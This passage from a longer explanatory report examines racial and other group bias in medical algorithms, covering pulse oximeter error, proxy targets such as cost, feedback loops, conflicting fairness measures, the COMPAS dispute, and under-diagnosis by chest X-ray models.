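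Martin and colleagues tested cheap home oximeters on critically ill people, whose poor circulation may worsen the error. Their results may not carry over to healthier people at home or to hospital-grade oximeters. Earlier evidence was mixed. Of two large studies that judged skin tone by eye or by similar subjective methods, one found more overestimation on darker skin and the other found no effect. The 2026 result is more convincing because the study measured skin tone, included many patients and found consistent results across all five devices.

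Da Silva and colleagues attribute the fault to manufacturers who first calibrated oximeters on too narrow a range of people. Recent work in physics attributes more of it to the light source. Ordinary oximeters use LEDs, which emit a spread of wavelengths, and pigment filters some more than others. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, modelled the risk of hidden low oxygen from published error figures. They argue that LEDs raise this risk for every patient with some melanin, Black or white, and propose using light of a single wavelength. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports a pilot study of a prototype that uses such light. As oxygen fell, readings from ordinary devices increasingly differed by skin tone, while the laser readings showed almost no difference.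 The device isn't yet approved for clinical use, and a pilot can't settle the matter. If the physics is right, recalibrating LED devices on more varied volunteers would only produce a compromise between skin tones.

### From a misread oxygen level to a biased model

Oxygen readings are common inputs to medical AI, so the instrument's error becomes the model's error. Suppose a model learns how often patients with a reading of 94 get worse. Among light-skinned patients, who supply 80% of the records, 8% do. Dark-skinned patients with the same reading have less oxygen in their blood, and 18% of them get worse. A model with no information about skin tone gives everyone a risk of

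0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18% = 10%.

The model's predicted risk is correct on average but far too low for the darker-skinned patients. An auditor who splits the results by skin tone can see the error, because staff don't rely on the oximeter to find out which patients got worse. Whether developers should give such a model the patient's race is a separate dispute.

If the target comes from the oximeter, the auditor sees nothing wrong. This can happen with sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly falters during the night. A common way of grading its severity counts a faltering breath only if the oximeter registers a large enough fall in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in which this method detected roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow in Black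 participants than in white participants. One would expect this from the pig experiment, because a weakened signal makes a real fall in oxygen look smaller. A model trained on those severity grades would learn the undercount and look accurate when tested against more grades from the same device.

An independent measurement is therefore the only reliable check. For oxygen, that means pairing arterial blood samples with oximeter readings from people whose skin tone has been measured. Recording skin tone directly also helps, because ethnic group is a poor substitute and is often missing. In the English study, hospital records gave it for only 737 of the 903 patients. The best fix is a better sensor, but until hospitals have one, Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to give more weight to the trend in a patient's readings than to any single value.

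### When the target is the wrong quantity

Databases don't record "need for care", so a developer who wants to predict it has to choose a proxy. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool whose makers had chosen cost as the proxy. American hospitals and insurers used the tool to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million Americans a year.

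The team obtained the scores of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked family doctors to consider their patients above the 55th percentile for it.

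The study was unusual because the researchers had the scores, the target and the patients' later health. They could therefore compare Black and white patients with the same score, and they found that the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This count depends on doctors having made the diagnoses, but laboratory results showed the same pattern, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores. The count may understate the gap, because Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, which gave doctors fewer chances to diagnose them.

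The tool looked fair when judged on cost, the target it was built to predict, because its predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. If anything, Black patients went on to cost slightly more than white patients with the same score. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Among the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. For example, a white patient and a Black patient with the same five conditions might cost $10,000 and about $8,200 a year. A model that predicted cost perfectly would rank the white patient higher, and the Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score. A better algorithm or more data would reproduce that ranking more exactly.

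Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients find it harder to reach care, even with insurance, because of transport, work or childcare. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In a trial the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

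To estimate the effect on the programme, the team simulated replacing the least ill white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result, the study's most quoted, is an upper estimate of what a developer could achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model has to predict.

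The team also trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the target they were trained to predict. For each model, the table shows what patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile accounted for.

| Target | Black share of highest-scoring patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
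| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new target predicted cost less well, but that matters only if the programme exists to find expensive patients. The makers could defend that aim, since saving money was part of the purpose, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes mostly work by preventing sudden crises and don't lower costs overall. A further weakness of all the targets is the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra help, since the study did not measure benefit.

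The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined health with cost, while keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

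A similar correction may be possible in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, which uses predicted spending to set payments to private health plans. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes researchers who compared predicted with actual spending by racial and ethnic group, set fairer spending targets and built two algorithms to meet them. Overall predictive performance did not decline. Adjusting the targets in this way is the kind of deliberate statistical bias that Danks and London allow for.

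Hospitals have been slow to make such checks routine. A researcher featured in Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI Few Testing for Bias* (2025) interviewed 13 academic medical centres about how they choose AI tools. Only four described considering equity at all, and at some centres a single person made the decisions. Seven years after the cost study, Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that American health systems are still adopting AI faster than the governance they need to detect inequity. This is one author's judgement rather than a survey finding.

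### Asking the patient instead of the doctor

A doctor's opinion can be a poor target too. Black patients with arthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) tests whether it comes instead from differences in the knees that the standard grades miss.

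Researchers trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade a doctor assigned. The doctors' standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain, adjusting for the grades would leave a gap of 9.1 points, and adjusting for the predictions would leave 5.7. The X-ray was the model's only input, so the additional part of the gap it explained must come from something visible in the image. A model trained to reproduce the doctors' grades would have missed this and still scored well when tested against those grades.

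The cost study and the knee study show a similar problem with choosing a target. Cost depends on how much care a person received, and a doctor's grade depends on what doctors have learned to look for. A pain report comes directly from the patient, but people describe pain differently, and a model that predicts pain doesn't show who would benefit from surgery. Pierson and colleagues attributed their model's success partly to the racial and economic diversity of its training set, so the new target might have worked less well if the model had been trained on a less diverse group of patients.

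Testing against a bad target cannot reveal that the target is bad, so evaluators have to compare it with a different measure of the same need, separately for each group, as both teams did.

### New patients and new places

A model with sound data and a sensible target can still become biased when a hospital or clinic uses it. Da Silva and colleagues warn that an algorithm from a well-equipped specialist hospital may perform poorly in a rural clinic. Suppose the hospital's staff order a certain blood test only for patients they are worried about. The model learns that a patient with no result is probably safe. A rural clinic without a laboratory has no results for anyone, so the model underestimates the risk to all its patients, including the very ill. The model is then biased against rural patients as a group, even though it doesn't use where people live as an input.

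The simplest way to notice this is to run the model on local patients for a while with its alerts switched off, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes in each group. The clinic can then retune the model, or ask the developer to remove inputs that depend on one hospital's habits. Health systems in Latin America and the Caribbean often import devices and AI tools without any such systematic local check.

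### Feedback from past decisions

A system's decisions can also shape the data that it later learns from. Suppose 10% of people in each of two districts have an undiagnosed disease. Past records show 60 cases in the north and 40 in the south, only because the north used to get more check-ups. A health service now allocates 500 check-ups a year in proportion to recorded cases, giving 300 to the north and 200 to the south. These check-ups find 30 cases in the north and 20 in the south. The ratio of recorded cases therefore stays at 60 to 40, and will remain there as long as the service allocates check-ups this way, even though the disease is equally common in both districts.

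A more aggressive rule makes the disparity worse. If the service sends all 500 check-ups to the district with more recorded cases, it finds 50 new cases in the north and none in the south, and the recorded totals go from 60 and 40 to 110 and 40. Each year's data will appear to confirm the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues mention a similar problem in policing, where models predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups.

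Treatment creates a subtler feedback loop. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to start antibiotics early and the patient's organs never begin to fail. The record then shows a patient without sepsis, and a model retrained on it will give the next such patient a lower score. The alert can also increase the number of recorded cases. It leads staff to order cultures and antibiotics, two of the three entries that define sepsis in the records, so a patient whose organs worsen for some other reason may count as a case. Nobody can tell from the label alone which of these happened. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a version of this problem and ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the extra-care programme on the health measures they used to judge the scores.

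To find such loops, a hospital needs a log of every alert and what staff did next. It also needs some data that the model's decisions did not influence, so that it can break them. In the example, the service could reserve 50 check-ups in each district for people chosen at random. These check-ups would find about 5 cases in each district, and after a few years the results would show that the north is no sicker than the south.

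### Clinicians who follow the tool unevenly

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a tool catches 80% of the ill patients in each of two groups, but doctors act on 90% of its correct alerts for one group and 60% for the other. The tool then leads to treatment for 72% of ill patients in the first group and 48% in the second, yet a test of the software alone would show no difference. Such behaviour is plausible, given research cited by Arias-Duart and colleagues in which women with pain received fewer opioids than men and more antidepressants and mental health referrals.

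People often hope that clinicians will notice a tool's bias and correct it. The cost study gives some evidence on this, because doctors had a say in who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled the same numbers at each score by lottery. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by the study's own statistical test the difference could easily be chance. If the hospital had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black. So the doctors mostly did not pick out the sicker Black patients among those with the same scores, although other factors that affected enrolment, such as eligibility rules, may explain part of the gap.

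A hospital can detect uneven use by comparing how often staff act on alerts for patients in each group who have similar scores. Because retraining the model won't change what staff do, the hospital has to change how the alert reaches them, for example by showing the family doctor a patient's untreated conditions next to the score.

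## Measures of fairness between groups and why they conflict

To check whether a system treats two groups alike, an auditor has to choose which numbers to compare. Suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 people each for a disease that is twice as common in group A as in group B. The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
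| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Well and flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 24% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The table shows the same error rates for both groups, but the tool flags more people in group A, and its flags there are correct more often. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the tool is fair if they used different measures.

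### Five measures and the complaints behind them

In the formulas below, P(flag | ill, A) means the share of ill people in group A whom the tool flags, and the other expressions follow the same pattern.

Equal flag rates require that

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B).

People make this complaint when a system distributes something good or bad and their group gets too little or too much of it, for example when a hiring tool shortlists few women. The tool in the table fails this measure, but so would a perfect tool, which would flag 200 people in group A and 100 in group B. To match the 240 people flagged in group A, the tool would have to flag at least 140 people in group B who are not ill. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the measure well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require proportionate shares, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

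Equal error rates require that

P(flag | ill, A) = P(flag | ill, B) and P(flag | well, A) = P(flag | well, B).

This complaint comes from people the system got wrong, such as a patient whose illness it missed or a defendant who was scored as high-risk but stayed out of trouble. They want to know whether someone in the same condition but in the other group would have faced the same risk of an error. The tool in the table passes this test.

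Equal positive predictive value requires that

P(ill | flag, A) = P(ill | flag, B).

Here the complaint comes from people who have to act on flags, and from flagged people who suspect that the system needs less evidence to flag their group. Two in three flags are right in group A, but fewer than half are in group B. A doctor who notices this may take flags in group B less seriously, and then ill people in that group will get less treatment even though the tool catches them as often as ill people in group A. The LessWrong essay *appearing unfair in the wrong direction* lists more than ten names for this and similar measures, including "predictive parity" in criminology and the "hit rate test" in economics.

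Calibration within groups requires, for every score s, that

P(ill | score s, A) = P(ill | score s, B) = s.

Calibration matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability. If a score of 20% means a 20% risk for men and a 30% risk for women, a doctor who treats everyone with a score above 25% will leave women with a 30% risk untreated. Calibration doesn't guarantee equal positive predictive value. Suppose a tool flags everyone with a score above 50%, and the flagged people all score 90% in group A and 60% in group B. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, positive predictive value is 90% in group A and 60% in group B.

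The counterfactual test compares outputs for single cases:

output(case, stated group A) = output(case, stated group B).

An auditor takes a record, changes only the stated group, runs the system again and looks for a difference. The test addresses the complaint of an individual who suspects that the same facts would have led to a different decision for someone of another race or sex. It is also practical, because the auditor doesn't need to know who was really ill. But it detects only bias that enters through the stated group. The tool that used cost as a proxy for illness would have passed, since race was not among its inputs. A chest X-ray model often has no stated group to change, although Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe evidence that neural networks can recognise a patient's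 race from the image. The stated group also can't always be changed on its own. If an auditor changes "male" to "female" in the record of a man with prostate cancer, the record no longer describes a realistic patient.

### Why matching one measure breaks another

Could the developer of the screening tool bring positive predictive value in group B up to 67% and leave the error rates equal? A short calculation rules it out. Write p for the base rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of ill people the tool misses. Correct flags then make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group and false alarms make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The number of false alarms per correct flag is (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is positive predictive value. Putting these together gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

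FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this comes to 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%, as in the table. For group B, with the same positive predictive value and the same sensitivity, it comes to

0.111 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.4%.

The tool would have to raise 40 false alarms in group B instead of 90. A well person in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a well person in group B. The developer couldn't achieve this just by raising group B's threshold, because that would also make the tool miss more ill people in group B. The developer would need a more accurate test for that group.

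Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. It concerns three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the condition get the same average score in both groups.

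A scoring method can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the available facts about each person are enough to know for certain whether that person has the condition.

The proof needs only one equation per group. Calibration means that, among people who share a score, the scores add up to the number who are ill. Summed over the whole group, this makes the average score equal to the base rate p. Let y be the average score of ill people and x the average score of well people. Then

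(1 − p)x + py = p, which is the same as x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

In group A this gives x = (1 − y)/4 and in group B it gives x = (1 − y)/9. If ill people score 60% on average in both groups, well people must average 10% in group A and 4.4% in group B. The same x and y satisfy both equations only when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning every ill person scores 100% and every well person scores zero. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. A developer could then meet all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate as a score, although such a tool would be useless for telling ill people from well people.

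The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a panel of doctors. It also rules out an exception that the identity allows. A tool that never raises a false alarm has a positive predictive value of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it can also miss the same share of ill people in each, say half, whatever the base rates. But the risk of illness among unflagged people then differs, at 11% in group A (100 out of 900) and 5% in group B (50 out of 950). Calibrated scores would have to reflect that difference, so the average score of ill people would differ between the groups.

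### The dispute over COMPAS

Researchers turned to this problem because of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts use the scores in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer questions about their lives, including prior arrests, work and drug use, but not about race.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. It counted any score above 4 as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had higher-risk scores. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had lower-risk scores. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

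Northpointe, the company that made the tool, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica* and argued from positive predictive value, which here is the share of defendants with higher-risk scores who went on to reoffend. ProPublica had itself reported this share as 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). Other critics showed that the scores were also roughly calibrated for both groups.

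Both sides calculated correctly. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates and the predictive values and shares of missed reoffenders above, the identity gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica found.

Unequal base rates made some gap unavoidable, but they did not determine its size. If COMPAS had missed 38% of reoffenders in each group, with a positive predictive value of 61% in both, the false positive rates would have been 41% and 25%, a gap of 16 points instead of 21. So Northpointe could not fairly attribute the whole difference to unequal base rates.

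Chouldechova also calculates how the gap would affect sentences under a simple rule in which everyone with a high score gets the longest penalty allowed and everyone else gets the shortest. If the two penalties differ by 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 12 × (0.449 − 0.235) = 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. When a flag brings help instead of punishment, such as extra nursing care, false positives do little harm to the people flagged, and the people harmed most are those the tool missed.

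The base rates are open to doubt. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the two-year reoffending rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the error rates but does change predictive value. If the error rates stay the same, the overall share of defendants rated higher-risk who reoffended falls from 61% to about 52%. "Reoffending" here also means a new arrest, so part of the difference in base rates may come from closer policing of Black neighbourhoods.

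### How much the conflict matters

An auditor may accept small gaps instead of exact equality, and in some real cases approximate equality is enough. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. If the screening tool had a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, its positive predictive value would be 96% in group A and 91% in group B, a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 20.

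The conflict is greater when the disease is rare. With base rates of 2% and 1%, the same excellent tool would have predictive values of 66% and 49%. To equalise these values without changing the sensitivity, the false positive rate in the second group would have to fall from 1% to 0.5%. The resulting gap in false positive rates would look trivial as a difference, at half a percentage point, but large as a ratio, because the first group's rate would be twice the second's.

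Another way to avoid the conflict is to weaken one of the conditions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a criterion called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which is compatible with equal error rates even outside trivial cases. The impossibility therefore depends on how strict a form of calibration is required. A doctor who needs a score of 20% to mean a 20% risk still needs full calibration.

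Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven criteria and argues that only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. He imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then assigning people at random to two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. An algorithm reports the chance on each label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

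If the coins land as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal and the scores are calibrated. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the share of heads missed is 10% and 40%, the positive predictive value is 75% and 60%, and the share of people flagged is 60% and 50%. Nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room, and no algorithm could predict better. Hedden concludes that a fair algorithm can fail all these measures, so none of them is a necessary condition of fairness.

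The gaps arise because risk is spread differently in the two rooms. Room A has mostly clear cases and room B has mostly borderline ones, and any predictor makes more mistakes on borderline cases. The spread of risk also explains why the Epic sepsis model missed most of the young patients with sepsis. An error rate lumps together people near the threshold and people far from it. *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, a blog post that includes the statistician Goel's abstract, warns that enforcing equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Goel would rather decision-makers treat people with similar risks similarly.

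The coin example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but it is less helpful for understanding real systems. The coins come labelled, whereas whether a patient is a borderline case depends on what the developer chose to measure. Suppose 100 people in group B each have a predicted risk of 50%. A further blood test might show that 50 of them are certainly ill and the other 50 certainly well. If the developer collected that test for group A but not for group B, group B's higher error rate comes from that choice, and the calibrated scores would not reveal it. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and the facts recorded about them. *People are not coins*, a reply summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that the criteria remain relevant, and may even be necessary, for some of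 the most widely used systems.

Calibration is a less reliable test of fairness than the coin example suggests. In the screening example, a developer could give everyone in group B a score of 10%, the group's base rate, while still predicting carefully for group A. The scores would be calibrated in both groups, but with a threshold of 15% the tool would miss all 100 ill people in group B. A score can also be calibrated for men and for women but wrong for particular age groups. If half the men who score 20% are young with a true risk of 10%, and half are old with a true risk of 30%, the errors cancel out across men as a whole. Only perfect prediction is calibrated for every possible group, because one possible group is exactly the people who turn out to be ill.

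Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that even calibration is necessary for fairness, because people don't assume that a lack of it in ordinary hiring is unfair bias. Hedden's more useful point may be the practical one that an unfair outcome doesn't necessarily require a change to the predictions. He compares the problem to that of a city that charges drivers at rush hour and worries about the effect on the poor. The city can keep the charge and cut income tax for people on low earnings.

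### Under-diagnosis in chest X-ray models

A dispute similar to the one over COMPAS arose in medicine. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three large American collections totalling 707,626 images. The networks had to predict from the image alone whether the label "no finding" applied, meaning that the radiologist's report mentioned none of the diseases on a list. The team defined under-diagnosis as a prediction of "no finding" for a patient whose labels did include a disease. In the terms used so far, this error is a missed patient, but papers on this subject call it a false positive because the model predicts "no finding".

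In the collection from a Boston hospital, the networks more often under-diagnosed women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups were often under-diagnosed even more. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. The team took this as a sign that the networks were wrongly declaring these patients healthy, since random noise would have raised both kinds of error. One of the three collections showed the reverse, with more under-diagnosis among men and patients over 80. But it came from a research hospital with unusual patients, and the result for patients over 80 was based on 37 images.

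The measures conflict in the study's own results. Among patients the model declared healthy, the share who were really ill tended to be lower for women and younger patients, because fewer of them were ill to begin with. The same happens in the screening example. If the tool's sensitivity in group B fell to 70%, it would miss 30% of the ill people there and 20% in group A. But only 30 of the 840 unflagged people in group B would be ill (3.6%), compared with 40 of the 760 in group A (5.3%). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the miss rate because, if a hospital uses such a model to decide whom a doctor sees first, an ill patient declared healthy will wait.

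Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, replied that the experiment could not support its conclusion, partly because of the mix of patients. In the Stanford collection, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40. With a single threshold for everyone, groups that differ this much in age and disease will have different error rates even if the link between image and disease is the same in all of them. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, made a similar point, and the original team published a response to both critiques.

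Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the labels. If doctors under-diagnose some group, the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Suppose 100 people in the group are ill and doctors recorded only 80 of them. A model that copies the doctors will look perfect, and a model that finds all 100 will appear to make 20 mistakes. This is a serious problem for measuring under-diagnosis, but it doesn't explain the 2021 result very well. The better model's 20 apparent mistakes are false alarms, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in the under-served groups. Labels biased in this way were more likely to hide under-diagnosis than to create the appearance of it, so the objection about the mix of patients is stronger.

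Glocker and colleagues tested that objection a year later. They trained similar networks and set one threshold so that 20% of all patients with disease were wrongly declared healthy. Then they resampled the test set so that each racial group had the same mix of ages and the same rate of disease.

| Patients compared | Original test set: Black, white | Redrawn test set: Black, white |
|---|---|---|
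| Ill but declared "no finding", Stanford | 23%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Ill but declared "no finding", Boston | 25%, 19% | 21%, 20% |
| Fluid around the lungs, missed, Stanford | 29%, 23% | 28%, 22% |
| Fluid around the lungs, missed, Boston | 21%, 16% | 20%, 15% |

Differences in age and disease account for nearly all of the racial gap for "no finding", but almost none of it for fluid around the lungs. The networks ranked patients about equally well among Black and white patients, but the same threshold fell at a different point for each group, so the networks missed more disease and raised fewer false alarms among Black patients.

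Explaining the gap does not remove it, however, because the Boston hospital treats its actual patients, and a quarter of the ill Black patients among them would be declared healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that unequal under-diagnosis harms a group even when a difference in disease rates causes it. The hospital can see from the original test set who will be missed, while the redrawn one helps an engineer find the cause.

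Later evidence partly supports the complaint about labels. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists looked again at images from the Stanford collection. The original reports left out an enlarged heart in 43.8% of the cases where at least one radiologist thought it was definitely or probably present. That is a loose test, since one radiologist's "probably" was enough, and a report may leave out something the doctor saw but thought unimportant. The figure also doesn't show whether reports omit more for some groups than for others.

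One way to address bad labels is to test models on images that radiologists have newly labelled. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with written reports, on 666 such images from Stanford. It detected disease about as well as three radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. This makes it harder to attribute the model's gaps entirely to bad labels. However, the test is small, and if it has the same racial mix as the full collection, only about 36 of the images come from Black patients.

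The mathematical conflict also appears in trained models. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, some of them with algorithms that enforce fairness. For "no finding", the models with smaller gaps in under-diagnosis tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Equal error rates at one hospital also did not guarantee equal error rates elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient trait, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps on outside data.

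Recent audits therefore report errors for each disease separately, at the threshold a hospital would use. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still over-diagnose one and under-diagnose the other. The paper scores error-rate gaps on a scale where 0 means all groups have the same rates. An ordinary model for three common chest conditions scored 0.34 for age, 0.32 for race and 0.11 for sex. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham and Nguyen, 2026) looks at rare findings, for which a model can rank patients acceptably and still place most of those who are ill below the threshold. On the Boston images, choosing thresholds more carefully reduced the share of missed cases from 87% to 74% and lowered the miss rate in the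 worst-served groups by sex, age, race and insurance.

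## Whether a medical model should use race or sex

If one threshold falls at different points for different groups, as it did in the chest X-ray models, a developer might tell the model which group each patient belongs to, or remove that information so that the model treats everyone alike. A third option is to keep an attribute such as race or sex out of the model but use it to test the results. The makers of the cost-based tool for extra care left race out, and outside researchers could find its bias only because the hospital had recorded each patient's race elsewhere.

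The misread oxygen levels illustrate the choice. In that example, a model that saw only an oximeter reading of 94 gave everyone a 10% risk of getting worse, when the true risk was 8% for light-skinned patients and 18% for dark-skinned ones. Now give the model each patient's recorded race. Suppose that 20 patients in 100 have dark skin, and that the hospital lists 20 as Black, of whom 16 have dark skin and 4 have light skin. The model learns a risk of

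(16 × 18% + 4 × 8%) / 20 = 16%

for patients listed as Black and 8.5% for everyone else. If doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 12%, 16 of the 20 dark-skinned patients now get treatment, where before none did. But the other four, whom the hospital lists under another race, drop from 10% to 8.5%, even further from their true risk. Four light-skinned patients get treatment they don't need. A model with a measurement of skin tone would give all 100 the right risk.

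Race helps here because it carries information about something nobody measured, and it misleads wherever a person doesn't fit the category.

### Models that can read race from an image

A model may still detect a patient's race when race isn't one of its inputs. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They used three large collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, along with CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck and hand. They measured how often a network rated a patient from a racial group as more likely to belong to it than a patient from outside it. Guessing would score 50%. The networks scored 97% to 99% on chest X-rays from the collection they were trained on, and 91% to 98% on X-rays from the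 other two. On mammograms they scored 81%.

Radiologists widely believe this task is almost impossible for a person, though the paper's main text doesn't report any test of radiologists on it.

The team then looked for the clue the networks were using. Body mass index alone gave a score of 55%, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 61%. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 65%. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, made little difference, and one ninth of the picture was usually enough. The networks even did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that developers may be unable to make an imaging model "colorblind" by removing features. (Developers who delete race words from a language model's prompt face a similar difficulty, because other details can hint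 at race.)

Later work points to several indirect clues to a patient's race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested in Los Angeles. The networks scored 85% for sex but only 63% to 71% for race. The team then changed the mix of patients in the training data. The score for race was 57% when the white and non-white groups had equal shares of men and women. It rose towards 84%, about as high as the score for sex, as the team made the white patients nearly all men and the others nearly all women. A network can appear to recognise race when it has learned to recognise something else that differs between the groups in its data.

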